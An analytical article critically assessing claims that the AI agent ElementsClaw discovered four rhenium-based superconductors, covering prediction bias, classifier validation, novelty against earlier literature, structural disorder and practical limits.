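None of this explains why the predictions were consistently too high. The most likely reason is selection. A search that picks crystals for their high predicted critical temperatures also tends to pick those whose temperatures the tool overestimates. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it occurs even when the tool's predictions are right on average.

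The team's list of 66 known superconductors missing from SuperCon3D shows the effect, because it gives both the predicted and the measured value for each. The table below covers half of that list, in three groups sorted by prediction:

| Group | Materials | Average prediction | Average measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four highest predictions | 4 | 26.4 K | 8.0 K |
| Predictions from 6.9 to 10.3 K | 16 | 8.4 K | 6.3 K |
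| The 13 lowest predictions | 13 | 5.3 K | 4.6 K |

The lowest predicted transition temperatures are nearly right on average, but the highest are three times too high. The two worst cases among the high predictions are a form of molybdenum nitride, predicted at 33.8 K but measured at 5 K, and the graphite compound SrC6, predicted at 21.3 K but measured at 1.6 K.

The predictions for Hf21Re25 and, probably, Zr3ScRe8 fall within the range of the middle group. The average error in this group is modest, but individual errors are large in both directions. CaSi2 had a predicted transition temperature of 6.9 K and a measured one of 1.6 K, while V3Al had a predicted temperature of 7.8 K and a measured one of 10.4 K. The result for Hf21Re25 would not be unusual in this group. However, the list makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out all the materials that had a high prediction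 but did not superconduct.

### The failure of Zr2VRe3

The classifier, Elements-C, ranked Zr2VRe3 joint first with Hf21Re25. Its predicted critical temperature was the second highest among the 53 candidates that passed the filters. The team also ran the slow quantum-mechanical calculation for this compound, and the result again suggested superconductivity.

The laboratory made the compound without trouble, and the X-ray pattern matched the intended structure. But the resistance did not reach zero at any temperature down to 2 K, and the weak magnetic signal at 8.5 K came from at most about 1 percent of the sample's volume. The main text gives only 0.3 percent, and the correction for the sample's shape can't explain the difference because it hardly changes such small values.

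The team attributes this signal to an impurity but doesn't identify it. ZrV2 is an obvious candidate. It is a cubic Laves phase that contains two of the same three elements and superconducts at about 8.5 K. One percent of it could easily go undetected in the X-ray pattern.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of Zr2VRe3 itself to superconduct to magnetism. They say its vanadium atoms are magnetic and break up the electron pairs, an effect left out of the calculations behind the training data. This is possible, but what is known about vanadium counts against it. Pure vanadium superconducts at 5.4 K, V3Si at about 17 K, and V3Ga, which is on the team's own list of known superconductors, at 15 K. The superconductors ZrV2 and V3Al also contain far more vanadium than Zr2VRe3 does. In most such metals, vanadium's outer electrons spread through the crystal, and the atoms have no lasting magnetic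 moment. Vanadium can be magnetic when its atoms are far apart in a metal such as gold, but the team reports no measurement of a magnetic moment in Zr2VRe3.

It would be easy to measure whether the vanadium atoms are magnetic. Atoms with a magnetic moment make a metal's susceptibility rise in a characteristic way as it cools, and the instrument Wang used for the superconducting tests can record this at higher temperatures. A calculation that allows the vanadium atoms to become magnetic would be another quick check.

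Zr2VRe3 may be an ordinary superconductor that nobody has cooled far enough, which would be a simpler explanation than magnetism. The critical temperature of Zr4VRe7 is about 2.6 K lower than that of ZrRe2, and Zr2VRe3 has twice as large a share of vanadium on the small sites as Zr4VRe7. If the critical temperature falls steadily as that share rises, it should be about 0.9 K in Zr2VRe3, well below the 2 K at which the measurements stopped. A line through two points is weak evidence, and magnetic atoms would also lower the critical temperature as their number grew, but the trend shows that magnetism isn't needed to explain the result.

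Vanadium can also fall between magnetic and non-magnetic. In vanadium metal, the electrons' spins come close to aligning, and their short-lived alignments weaken pairing. Calculations of pure vanadium's critical temperature need a μ* of about 0.3 to match experiment, three times the usual value. For a compound with a vibration frequency of 200 K and a μ* of 0.1, a critical temperature of 11 K corresponds to a λ of 0.87. Raising μ* to 0.3 while keeping λ the same lowers the critical temperature to 1.4 K. Treating the spin effects as extra repulsion is crude, but it shows how a standard calculation could predict 11 K for a compound that shows no superconductivity at 2 K.

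In discussing the failure, the supplement lists defects, impurities and small departures from the ideal composition as reasons why theory and experiment diverge. It argues that this gap makes Elements-C valuable, because the classifier learned from experimental results. Yet Elements-C gave Zr2VRe3 as high a probability as any other candidate. The failure is evidence that the classifier has the same weakness it is supposed to correct, or at least that its probabilities are too high.

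### How good is the classifier?

DAMO advertised a score of 0.996 for predicting superconductivity, 凤凰网科技 reported. The paper gives it as 0.99. The score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen superconductor from the test data higher than a randomly chosen non-superconductor. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

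The test data contained 155 positive and 161 negative examples:

| | Actual superconductors | Actual non-superconductors |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as superconductors | 153 | 7 |
| Classified as non-superconductors | 2 | 154 |

The team counted every published version of a crystal as a separate example, so the 158 superconductors found in the literature search yielded 1,138 positive structures. The team used 983 of these for training and 155 for testing, and kept all versions of a crystal in the same set.

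But the test is much smaller than it looks, because different versions of one crystal nearly always get the same answer and so add little information. The team set aside roughly a tenth of the original crystals, which would be about 16 superconductors and 38 non-superconductors. The seven false alarms could all come from one or two materials. Even if the classifier identified all 16 superconductors, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in six at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

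The team also used the same data to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of the classifier that did best on them. The AUC is therefore somewhat optimistic, and a fair estimate would need materials not used at any stage of training. In addition, chemically similar materials could end up on opposite sides of the split, and V3Al, for example, is easy to classify after training on V3Ga.

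Some of the negatives may have been easy to classify too, because telling a typical oxide insulator from a metal alloy takes little knowledge of superconductivity. The laboratory needs a tool that can tell superconducting metals from similar metals that don't superconduct. An AUC calculated only for intermetallic compounds would be more informative, and the team has the data to calculate it.

### Counting the hits

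The laboratory results are a better test than the AUC, although there are few of them. Leaving out HfZrRe, which the agent had rejected, the team made seven compositions as candidates and counts six as superconductors. How impressive this is depends on the standard for a hit, and on whether the three mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium count separately:

| Standard for a hit | Out of seven compositions | Out of five, with the hafnium–zirconium mixtures as one |
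|---|---|---|
| The team reports superconductivity | 6 | 4 |
| Good evidence that much of the sample superconducts | 5 | 3 |
| Measured critical temperature above 4 K | 4 | 2 |

The last row shows whether each compound superconducts above 4 K, the agent's own condition for listing it. Hf21Re25 and Zr4VRe7 do not, although the agent listed them as materials that should. These misses count against the predictions, though they hardly matter to someone who only wants new superconductors.

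With only seven samples, six hits are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 42 percent to nearly 100 percent. The samples were also not independent, which makes the rate even more uncertain.

Searches for new superconductors usually succeed far less often. In a four-year Japanese project under the chemist Hideo Hosono, specialists chose about 1,000 materials to examine and found several tens of new superconductors, a success rate of a few percent. *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* reports that feeding laboratory results back into the model more than doubled its success rate, but four rounds produced only one new superconductor, plus five known ones missing from the training data.

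ElementsClaw's hit rate was perhaps twenty times that of Hosono's specialists, but this probably owes more to the choice of chemical family than to the accuracy of the tools. Hosono's project looked for unfamiliar kinds of superconductor, where most attempts fail. All seven of ElementsClaw's candidates consist mainly of rhenium with zirconium or hafnium, and most are small modifications of a known superconductor.

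The 543 materials that earlier researchers had tested, all with predictions above 4 K, give a fairer measure of Elements-T. In the lowest range of predictions, 15.9 percent were superconductors. The share rose with the predicted temperature, reaching 72.4 percent for predictions above 15 K, even though high predictions are the least reliable estimates of the actual transition temperature. These rates are lower than the laboratory success rate, but they come from many more materials with a much wider range of chemistry.

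### What this implies for the 68,000 candidates

If the same rates held for the 68,000 candidates in the announcement, between 11,000 and 49,000 would be superconductors. The true number would probably be closer to 11,000, because high predictions are rare. But both figures are uncertain because the candidates differ from the 543 tested materials.

One difference should help, since the candidates also had to pass Elements-C. How much this adds depends on the share of superconductors, *p*, among the materials that reach the classifier. In its test, Elements-C recognised 98.7 percent of the superconductors and wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of the rest, so the share of accepted materials that really superconduct would be:

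$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.987\,p}{0.987\,p + 0.043\,(1 - p)}$$

If *p* is 29 percent, as it was among the tested materials, the precision is about 90 percent. If *p* is 3 percent, closer to the success rate of Hosono's project, the precision falls to about 41 percent. Nobody knows *p* for crystals that, for the most part, exist only in databases of calculations. The two rates in the formula come from a small and rather easy test, so the real precision is likely to be lower in both cases.

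The number of candidates is a reason for caution. In the first search, which used about 72,000 mostly experimental structures, roughly 0.7 percent passed both tools, counting the superconductors that were already known. In the search of 2.4 million calculated crystals, 2.8 percent passed, about four times the rate. The calculated collection may contain a higher proportion of metals, but some of the excess could also be false positives, because prediction tools tend to make more mistakes on materials unlike their training examples.

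Many of the crystals may also be impossible to make. When the team assembled the 2.4 million crystals, it accepted energies up to 0.08 eV per atom above the hull in the databases it filtered for stability, whereas the agent's limit for a candidate is 0.05 eV. The supplement says that Elements-T and Elements-C selected the 68,000 and describes no further stability check, so some of them would probably fail the test that HfZrRe4 had to pass.

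For a laboratory using the database, the candidates with the highest predicted temperatures are still the best place to look for superconductors, as long as nobody takes those temperatures literally. Measuring the quality of the whole list would take a different experiment, such as drawing 30 candidates at random, leaving out toxic and radioactive ones, and trying to make all of them. This would estimate the success rate to within about 18 percentage points and distinguish crystals that don't form from those that form but don't superconduct.

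## How new are the four compounds?

DAMO called all four compounds new, but a superconductor can be new in different ways. It may have a composition that nobody had made or a crystal structure that nobody had seen, or it may be a compound that chemists had known for years without discovering that it superconducts.

| Compound | Had anyone made it? | Had anyone seen this type of structure? | Had anyone reported that it superconducts? |
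|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | Apparently not | Yes, in ZrRe2 | Apparently not |
| HfZrRe4 | Apparently not | Yes, in ZrRe2 and HfRe2 | Apparently not |
| Zr4VRe7 | Apparently not, though GNoME had predicted it | Yes, in ZrRe2 | Apparently not |
| Hf21Re25 | Yes | Yes, in Zr21Re25 | Apparently not, and a 1962 test of a similar alloy was negative |

The structures in the table are based on the assumption that the P6/mmm label in the team's paper is a mistake. If it is, none of the four compounds has a new type of structure.

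Hf21Re25 isn't a new compound either. It has entries in two public databases, MPDS, where the agent found it, and the Materials Project, which lists it as *Materials Data on Hf21Re25*. Only its superconductivity could count as new. The other three are new mixtures of familiar ingredients, and their novelty depends on how much chemists could have predicted from those ingredients.

### The earlier record

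Chemists first made ZrRe2 in 1942, but only a few studies have looked at its properties since, according to Naher, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *First-Principles Investigation of the Pressure Dependent Physical Properties of Intermetallic Kagome ZrRe2*. *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2* cites a 1963 review by Matthias, Geballe and Compton and a 1970 paper by Giorgi and Szklarz for the compound's critical temperature and cell dimensions. In the sample Jin's group made, the resistance began to drop at 6.44 K, the heat capacity jumped at 6.27 K and the magnetic response began at 6.16 K.

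HfRe2 has a similar history. In *The Superconductivity of Some Intermetallic Compounds*, Blaugher, Taylor and Hulm (1962) tested alloys of hafnium and rhenium and found that a hexagonal phase with 33 percent hafnium, the composition of HfRe2, superconducts at 5.61 K.

The scandium compound is different. *Density of states and superconductivity in ScTc2 and ScRe2* (Stewart, Cort and Szklarz, 1982) gives a critical temperature of only 0.93 K for ScRe2.

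The best record of early work on mixtures is Roberts's *Survey of Superconductive Materials and Critical Evaluation of Selected Properties* (1976), which covers results up to March 1975, including materials that failed to superconduct. It lists ZrRe2 and HfRe2, with five references each, but no mixture of zirconium and rhenium with hafnium, scandium or vanadium. This supports the team's claim that the exact compositions were untested, though someone may have made such a mixture since 1975.

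Chemists had also replaced hafnium with zirconium in a superconducting vanadium compound half a century before ElementsClaw. HfV2 and ZrV2 are Laves phases that superconduct at about 9 K, and Roberts lists several studies that made the replacement step by step. The critical temperature rose to about 10 K near the middle of the series and fell again towards ZrV2.

### HfZrRe4 and the solid-solution argument

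ZrRe2 and HfRe2 have the same structure and similar critical temperatures, so a chemist would expect their mixtures to superconduct too. The simplest estimate of a mixture's critical temperature is the average of the parents' values, weighted by composition. The table uses 6.16 K for ZrRe2 and 5.61 K for HfRe2:

| Compound | Share of hafnium on the large sites | Weighted average | Measured (magnetic onset) |
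|---|---|---|---|
| HfZr3Re8 | 25% | 6.0 K | 5.9 K |
| HfZrRe4 | 50% | 5.9 K | 5.9 K |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | 75% | 5.7 K | 5.7 K |

All three estimates are within about 0.1 K of the measured values. Some of this agreement is luck, because the two parent values come from different laboratories and Roberts also lists a value below 5 K for HfRe2. Even with that lower value, a chemist would have predicted superconductivity at around 5 to 6 K in all three mixtures. The agent predicted only that they would superconduct above 4 K.

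Li and colleagues used similar terms for some of their samples in the introduction to the 29 April version, where they wrote that their six candidates included "three substitutional solid solutions", almost certainly the three hafnium–zirconium mixtures. The introduction to the later version omits the phrase.

The team could reply that nobody had measured these compositions and that even a plausible expectation needs testing. The vanadium mixtures in Roberts's survey support this, since they had higher critical temperatures than either parent. A similar rise in the rhenium series would have been worth knowing about, and ruling it out required an experiment.

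HfZrRe4 is the least novel of the four. Its composition lies between those of two known superconductors, and its critical temperature is as expected from interpolating between theirs.

### What an old rule predicts for scandium and vanadium

Averaging the parents is a weaker argument against the novelty of Zr3ScRe8 and Zr4VRe7, because ScRe2 has a much lower critical temperature than ZrRe2 and Zr4VRe7 has no obvious second parent. But a chemist in the 1960s could have used the physicist Bernd Matthias's observation that the critical temperatures of many metals and alloys depend on the average number of valence electrons per atom. Blaugher and colleagues described peaks near 4.5 and 6.5 electrons, so just below 6.5, removing electrons should lower the critical temperature.

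In this count, scandium contributes 3 electrons, zirconium and hafnium 4, vanadium 5 and rhenium 7. ZrRe2 therefore has 6.00 electrons per atom and ScRe2 has 5.67. A straight line between their critical temperatures gives an estimate for the other compounds:

| Compound | Valence electrons per atom | Estimate from the line | Measured (magnetic onset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 5.92 | 4.9 K | 6.5 K |
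| Zr4VRe7 | 5.83 | 3.5 K | 3.5 K |
| Zr2VRe3 | 5.67 | 0.9 K | no bulk superconductivity down to 2 K |

The line matches the result for Zr4VRe7 exactly, although it uses no data on vanadium compounds. For Zr2VRe3 it gives 0.9 K, and extending the trend from ZrRe2 to Zr4VRe7 gives the same value.

The rule is crude and can fail badly. Technetium has the same number of valence electrons as rhenium, so ScTc2 and ScRe2 have equal counts, yet ScTc2 superconducts at 10.9 K, at the time a record for a Laves phase. Stewart and colleagues attributed the difference to the density of states (the number of electron states available near the energy of the electrons that carry current), which is twice as high in ScTc2 as in ScRe2. Counting electrons is therefore most useful among closely related compounds, where the density of states changes gradually.

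The failure of Zr2VRe3 is one of the better replies to the sceptics. It is evidence that the experiments were informative, because it shows that not every mixture in this family superconducts at a few kelvin. But it gives little support to the idea that the agent could predict superconductivity better than a chemist. A rule from before 1962 would have ranked the compound last among the mixtures the team made, whereas the agent's tools ranked it at or near the top.

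Zr4VRe7 is a new composition, but the old rule could have predicted its critical temperature. Whether its corrected structure is also new depends on how its atoms are arranged.

Zr3ScRe8 is more surprising. According to the line, replacing a quarter of the zirconium with scandium should have lowered the critical temperature by more than a kelvin, but the measured value was slightly higher than that of ZrRe2. One explanation is that the density of states first rises as electrons are removed. Naher and colleagues calculate flat bands very close to the relevant energy in ZrRe2, where Jin's group had found none. Flat bands concentrate states in a narrow range of energy, which could produce such a rise.

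A duller explanation is that much of the scandium never entered the crystal, although the X-ray refinement suggests it did. Making two of the agent's other candidates, ZrScRe4 and ZrSc3Re8, could show which explanation is right. The line gives 3.5 K for the first and 2.2 K for the second. If they superconducted at 6 K or more, that would point to an unexpected effect of scandium, first seen in Zr3ScRe8. For now, Zr3ScRe8 has the strongest case of the three mixtures for being more than a routine variation.

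### Ordered compound or random mixture?

A formula such as Zr3ScRe8 can describe either an ordered compound, with scandium at the same position in every unit cell, or a random mixture. Chemists call ordered variants of a simple structure "colouring" variants because different elements, like colours, occupy sites that are equivalent in the simple structure. These variants are common enough among Laves phases that Gießelmann (2023) reviews them separately in *Laves phases*.

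The agent's tools work only with ordered crystals, since a computer model of a crystal has to put a definite atom in each position. Real samples that solidify from a melt are often random, because randomness lowers the free energy, the quantity that determines which arrangement is stable at a given temperature. For two elements that share the large sites of a Laves phase in proportions *x* and 1 − *x*, the change per atom is:

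$$\Delta G = \tfrac{1}{3}\,k_B T\,\left[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\right]$$

Here *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, and the factor of one third is there because a third of the atoms occupy large sites. Naher and colleagues give the melting point of ZrRe2 as about 2,750 K. At that temperature, with equal amounts of hafnium and zirconium, the formula gives a reduction of 0.055 eV per atom. To form near the melting point, an ordered arrangement would have to be more stable than the random one by at least this much. That is very unlikely for two metals as similar as hafnium and zirconium, so HfZrRe4 is almost certainly a random mixture. For scandium in Zr3ScRe8, the reduction is 0.044 eV per atom.

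X-rays could in principle show the difference. Ordering lowers the crystal's symmetry and produces extra peaks. In these peaks, the contributions of most atoms cancel, leaving only the contrast between the ordered elements. A peak's intensity is proportional to the square of the atoms' combined scattering, which depends on their number of electrons. The unit cell of HfZrRe4 contains 824 electrons. If two hafnium atoms alternate with two zirconium atoms, the contrast is at most 2 × 72 − 2 × 40, or 64 electrons. The extra peak would then have (64/824)², or about 0.6 percent, of the intensity of a peak to which every atom contributes fully.

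| Compound | Elements that would have to order | Rough maximum intensity of an extra peak |
|---|---|---|
| HfZrRe4 | Hafnium and zirconium | 0.6% |
| Zr4VRe7 | Vanadium and rhenium | 0.5% |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Zirconium and scandium | 0.07% |

A long, careful laboratory measurement might detect a peak of half a percent, but the scandium peak would probably disappear into the background. An ordered model and a random one would therefore fit an ordinary powder pattern almost equally well, so a good fit to the predicted structure doesn't show that the sample has the predicted order.

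Hafnium and rhenium scatter X-rays similarly, so an exchange between them would hardly show up. Such exchanges are plausible, because Hf3Re7 also forms the C14 structure even though it has more rhenium than the formula HfRe2 allows. The extra rhenium probably occupies some of the hafnium sites. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so how strongly an element scatters them doesn't depend on its number of electrons. Neutron diffraction would be a good way to locate the vanadium in Zr4VRe7, because vanadium, unlike rhenium, is almost invisible to it. It would also help with scandium, but not with telling hafnium from zirconium, because those two scatter neutrons about equally.

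The question matters most for Zr4VRe7, whose hexagonal structure Li and colleagues present as a correction of the one GNoME predicted. Randomly arranged vanadium would also look hexagonal, so both predicted structures may be simplified descriptions of the same alloy. The correction would be a discovery about the compound only if vanadium occupies the sites the agent assigned to it.

### The disputes over A-Lab and GNoME

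Chemists argued over the same problem after *Nature* published two papers in November 2023. In one, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski and colleagues described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. They reported that in 17 days it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Software chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray patterns.

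In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues examined each of A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated refinements unreliable and argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which elements share sites at random. The predictions had assigned each element its own site, so the software treated known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

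Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that a person could refine the patterns better, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a fair defence of the robotics, but it doesn't answer the objection about disorder, which is about what the samples were.

The other *Nature* paper introduced GNoME and its list of some 380,000 crystals predicted to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. These syntheses support GNoME's predictions of stability, but they don't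 show that a typical entry is interesting.

Some of these criticisms apply less to ElementsClaw, because people made the samples, the team measured a property as well as a structure, and the agent removed radioactive elements from its first search. There also seems to be no older record of the same mixtures under a different description. Such records were the main problem for A-Lab. Even if HfZrRe4 is a random alloy, it could still be one that nobody had tested.

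The objection about disorder does apply to how the team counts its discoveries and to its claims about structure. Li and colleagues don't list disorder among their work's limitations, although it affects three of the four announced compounds. They describe A-Lab as complementary to their own work, since it automates synthesis while ElementsClaw helps decide what to make. Both critiques came out two years before ElementsClaw, so neither assesses its compounds. The news coverage in July largely repeated DAMO's description of the compounds as new.

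### Hf21Re25 and a negative result from 1962

Most of these objections don't apply to Hf21Re25. It has its own structure, it isn't a mixture of two known superconductors, and nobody seems to have reported before that it superconducts. If the result holds, it is the most novel of the four.

An earlier test may contradict the reported superconducting transition of Hf21Re25 at 2.5 K. In 1962, Blaugher and colleagues examined HfRe2 and also a phase with about 50 percent hafnium, and they found no superconductivity in the latter down to 1.02 K. Hf21Re25 contains 46 percent hafnium and is the only hafnium–rhenium compound named in the ElementsClaw paper that is close to that composition. If it is the same phase, they should have seen the transition.

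The identification is uncertain because nobody knew the structure at the time. Blaugher and colleagues labeled this phase with the same letter as one with 14 percent hafnium, which has the alpha-manganese structure, so Roberts listed the 50 percent alloy under that structure. This is probably a mistake, because HfRe2 lies between the two compositions and the same phase would be unlikely to appear on both sides of it. An early Russian study, *Constitution Diagram of Hf-Re Alloy*, found three compounds and compared one to Zr2Re, so chemists hadn't agreed on the hafnium-rich part of the system. The structure type of Hf21Re25 became known only in 1986, through its zirconium counterpart.

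This history may explain why the agent's literature search left Hf21Re25 among the untested materials. The search counted only evidence about exactly the same crystal structure, which a 1962 paper could not have provided. This rule prevents false matches but also excludes old negative results on compounds whose structures chemists worked out later.

The team argued from the critical temperature of pure hafnium that leftover hafnium was not the source of the signal. The 1962 paper also weakens this argument. Blaugher and colleagues found a transition at 1.70 K in hafnium with 12.5 percent rhenium. In similar alloys of hafnium with molybdenum, they saw transitions at up to 2.5 K, and the transition temperature changed steeply with composition. These alloys have the crystal form that hafnium normally takes only when hot. Rapid cooling can preserve this form, and the Russian study found that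 added rhenium helps to stabilise it.

An arc furnace provides the rapid cooling, so leftover hafnium with rhenium dissolved in it is a more plausible source of the signal than the team's argument implies. But the only such alloy in the 1962 paper has a critical temperature of 1.70 K, and the leftover hafnium would need a higher one to explain a signal that begins at 2.5 K.

The one earlier test that may apply to Hf21Re25 found no superconductivity. This doesn't disprove the new claim, because the old sample may have been a different phase or had a somewhat different composition, but it does shift the burden of proof. Until someone shows that most of a well-characterised sample superconducts, Hf21Re25 is a known compound with a possible new property.

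## How do they compare with other superconductors, including others found with AI?

By temperature, the four compounds sit near the bottom of the range. Mercury has a higher critical temperature than two of them, and lead beats all four:

| Material | Kind | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Hf21Re25 | Rhenium compound | 2.5 K |
| Zr4VRe7 | Rhenium compound | 3.5 K |
| Mercury | Element | 4.2 K |
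| HfZrRe4 | Rhenium compound | 5.9 K |
| Zr3ScRe8 | Rhenium compound | 6.5 K |
| Lead | Element | 7.2 K |
| Niobium | Element | 9.3 K |
| Niobium–titanium (Nb-Ti) | Alloy for magnet wire | about 9.5 K |
| Nb3Sn | Compound for stronger magnets | 18 K |
| MgB2 | Conventional compound | 39 K |
| Gd0.8Th0.2FeAsO | Iron-based | 56.5 K |
| HgBa2CuO4.08 | Cuprate with one copper layer | 98 K |
| HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8 | Cuprate with three copper layers | about 133 K |
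| LaH10 | Hydride, at about 1.7 million atmospheres | about 250 K |

The values for the iron-based compound and the one-layer cuprate come from Lesser, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Electron-affinity difference distributions as an organizing principle for superconductivity*. The three-layer mercury cuprate held the ambient-pressure record for three decades. In July 2026, Irving (2026) reported a higher critical temperature at ambient pressure in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, and in August Posch (2026) also covered an ambient-pressure record in *Superconducting Temperature Record Set At Ambient Pressure*. The record temperature is more than twenty times the critical temperature of Zr3ScRe8.

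Hydrides, which are compounds rich in hydrogen, hold the record for the highest superconducting temperature, but only at extreme pressures (Albu Mustaf, K. P. and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*). In 2025 a group at Jilin University in China reported superconductivity at 298 K, or room temperature, in a hydride of lanthanum and scandium at roughly two million atmospheres.

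ElementsClaw was unlikely to find superconductors with the highest critical temperatures. Its training data are poorly suited to cuprates and iron-based compounds, and its check on whether a material can be made assumes ordinary pressure, which Li and colleagues acknowledge rules out the hydrides. The fairest comparison is therefore with MgB2, a conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure whose critical temperature is six times that of Zr3ScRe8.

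### What 2.5 to 6.5 K means in practice

Helium is the only practical coolant at these temperatures. It boils at 4.2 K at atmospheric pressure, so a bath of liquid helium at that temperature would make Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 superconduct, but not Zr4VRe7 or Hf21Re25. Pumping away the vapour cools the liquid further, to 3.5 K at about half of atmospheric pressure and 2.5 K at about a tenth. Laboratories do this routinely, but it makes already expensive equipment more costly and complex. Cuprates work in liquid nitrogen at 77 K, which is far cheaper than helium.

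Needing helium doesn't make a superconductor useless. Nb-Ti needs it too, and hospitals all over the world have scanners with Nb-Ti magnets. But a magnet has to run well below its critical temperature, because the field and the current it can tolerate both fall to zero there. Albu Mustaf and colleagues use a standard approximation for how the upper critical field falls from its value at absolute zero, *B*₀, as a superconductor warms:

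$$B_{c2} = B_0\;\frac{T_c^2 - T^2}{T_c^2 + T^2}$$

The team hasn't published critical fields for its compounds, but the parent compound, ZrRe2, allows a rough estimate. If Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4 had the same upper critical field as ZrRe2 at the lowest temperatures, 12.77 tesla, the formula would give about 5.2 tesla for Zr3ScRe8 and 4.2 tesla for HfZrRe4 at 4.2 K. At that temperature, Nb-Ti withstands about 11 tesla and Nb3Sn around 25.

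A wire also has to carry a large current while in the field. The current pushes on the magnetic vortices inside the superconductor, and if they move, the wire loses energy and heats up. Manufacturers therefore process the metal so that small defects hold the vortices in place. Commercial Nb-Ti carries roughly 3,000 amperes per square millimetre at 5 tesla and 4.2 K. Under those conditions, Zr3ScRe8 would be close to losing its superconductivity. How much current the new compounds could carry at lower fields is unknown, because it depends on processing that nobody has attempted.

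Making wire is another obstacle. Nb-Ti is a ductile alloy that factories can draw into fine filaments, whereas Laves phases are usually brittle. Nb3Sn is brittle too, but manufacturers wind the coil first and form the compound afterwards, and they accept the extra difficulty because Nb3Sn outperforms Nb-Ti. The better comparison may be with the Laves phases of vanadium with hafnium and zirconium, which superconduct up to about 10 K and withstand some 20 tesla at 4.2 K. Engineers studied them as magnet materials decades ago, but these compounds never displaced Nb3Sn.

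Zr3ScRe8 is 82 percent rhenium by mass. Rhenium makes up less than one part per billion of the Earth's crust, and producers recover it mainly as a by-product of copper and molybdenum mining. It costs well over a thousand dollars a kilogram, compared with tens of dollars for niobium. World output is only about 60 tonnes a year, most of which goes into jet engines. A full year's output would make about 73 tonnes of Zr3ScRe8, whereas the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider alone contain about 1,200 tonnes of Nb-Ti cable, including the copper around the filaments.

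Small devices are a more plausible use, because they need very little material and many of them run at a fraction of a kelvin anyway. Aluminium, a standard material for superconducting quantum bits, has a critical temperature of only 1.2 K. Such devices depend on the quality of thin films and their surfaces, which the team hasn't studied. The compounds would also compete with pure rhenium, a simpler material whose electroplated films superconduct at about 6 K.

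The four compounds are therefore of scientific rather than practical interest. Li and colleagues concede that Hf21Re25 is "not a high-performance discovery".

### Other rhenium superconductors

These temperatures are ordinary even among rhenium materials. Pure bulk rhenium superconducts below 1.7 K, but alloying it with neighbouring metals usually raises that limit considerably, to above 10 K in some molybdenum–rhenium alloys.

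When the agent surveyed mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, it found known superconductors including Zr5Re24 and Hf5Re24. These have the alpha-manganese structure, whose smallest repeating unit contains 5 zirconium or hafnium atoms and 24 rhenium atoms. Re6Zr, with a critical temperature of about 6.8 K, belongs to the same phase as Zr5Re24 but contains slightly more rhenium. Compounds in this group typically have critical temperatures between 5 and 9 K, similar to those of Zr3ScRe8 and HfZrRe4.

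Physicists study the group mainly because the alpha-manganese structure, unlike that of most crystals, has no inversion centre. An inversion centre is a point through which every atom can move to the opposite side and leave the crystal unchanged. In ordinary superconductors the two electrons of a pair have opposite spins, but without an inversion centre, pairs with parallel spins can mix in. This mixing should be stronger with heavy atoms such as rhenium, because they couple an electron's spin more strongly to its motion.

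In 2014, muon experiments on Re6Zr found weak magnetic fields that appeared when the material began to superconduct. A later experiment found similar fields in pure rhenium. Rhenium has an inversion centre, so the lack of one in Re6Zr no longer seemed a natural explanation, and researchers began to suspect rhenium itself. The amount of rhenium can't be the whole explanation, though, because Re3W is three quarters rhenium and shows no such fields.

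The possible fields in ZrRe2 add to this puzzle, since the compound has an inversion centre and less rhenium than Re3W. The hafnium–zirconium mixtures could help, because they keep the rhenium content and the structure fixed while hafnium gradually replaces the lighter zirconium. If the fields are real and depend only on the rhenium, they should hardly change across the series. This test is probably the best scientific reason to make HfZrRe4 again.

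### Superconductors that other AI searches found

Before Li and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2026, several groups had used machine learning to choose candidate superconductors and had then made them. The oldest example here, *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors*, is from 2022 and describes a model that used only chemical formulas because SuperCon contained too few crystal structures to train on. Experts picked the most promising predictions to test in the laboratory, and the results went back into the training data.

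Two projects at the University of Florida used crystal structures. In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (Gibson, Hire and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts how strongly lattice vibrations at each frequency bind electrons together, and the critical temperature follows from that. The team started with 1.3 million crystals, most of them generated by replacing elements in known structures with their neighbours in the periodic table. Quantum-mechanical calculations confirmed 741 stable candidates with critical temperatures above 5 K.

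The second project, *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (Prakash, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), generated crystal structures from scratch. It trained a model to remove noise from random arrangements of atoms, much as Elements-G does, and steered the model towards structures with a chosen critical temperature. The model produced 200,000 structures, of which 773 passed every check.

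Lesser and colleagues trained their model on the measured, rather than calculated, critical temperatures of 4,325 materials. The most informative feature was the difference between neighbouring atoms in electron affinity, the energy an atom releases when it gains an electron. Albu Mustaf and colleagues screened only one family of kagome compounds, those with the ratio 1:3:2, and then did detailed calculations on the best candidates.

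| Search | Compounds reported as made | New superconductors | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* | Fewer than 100 | A zirconium–indium–nickel phase | No figure for the phase | about 9 K |
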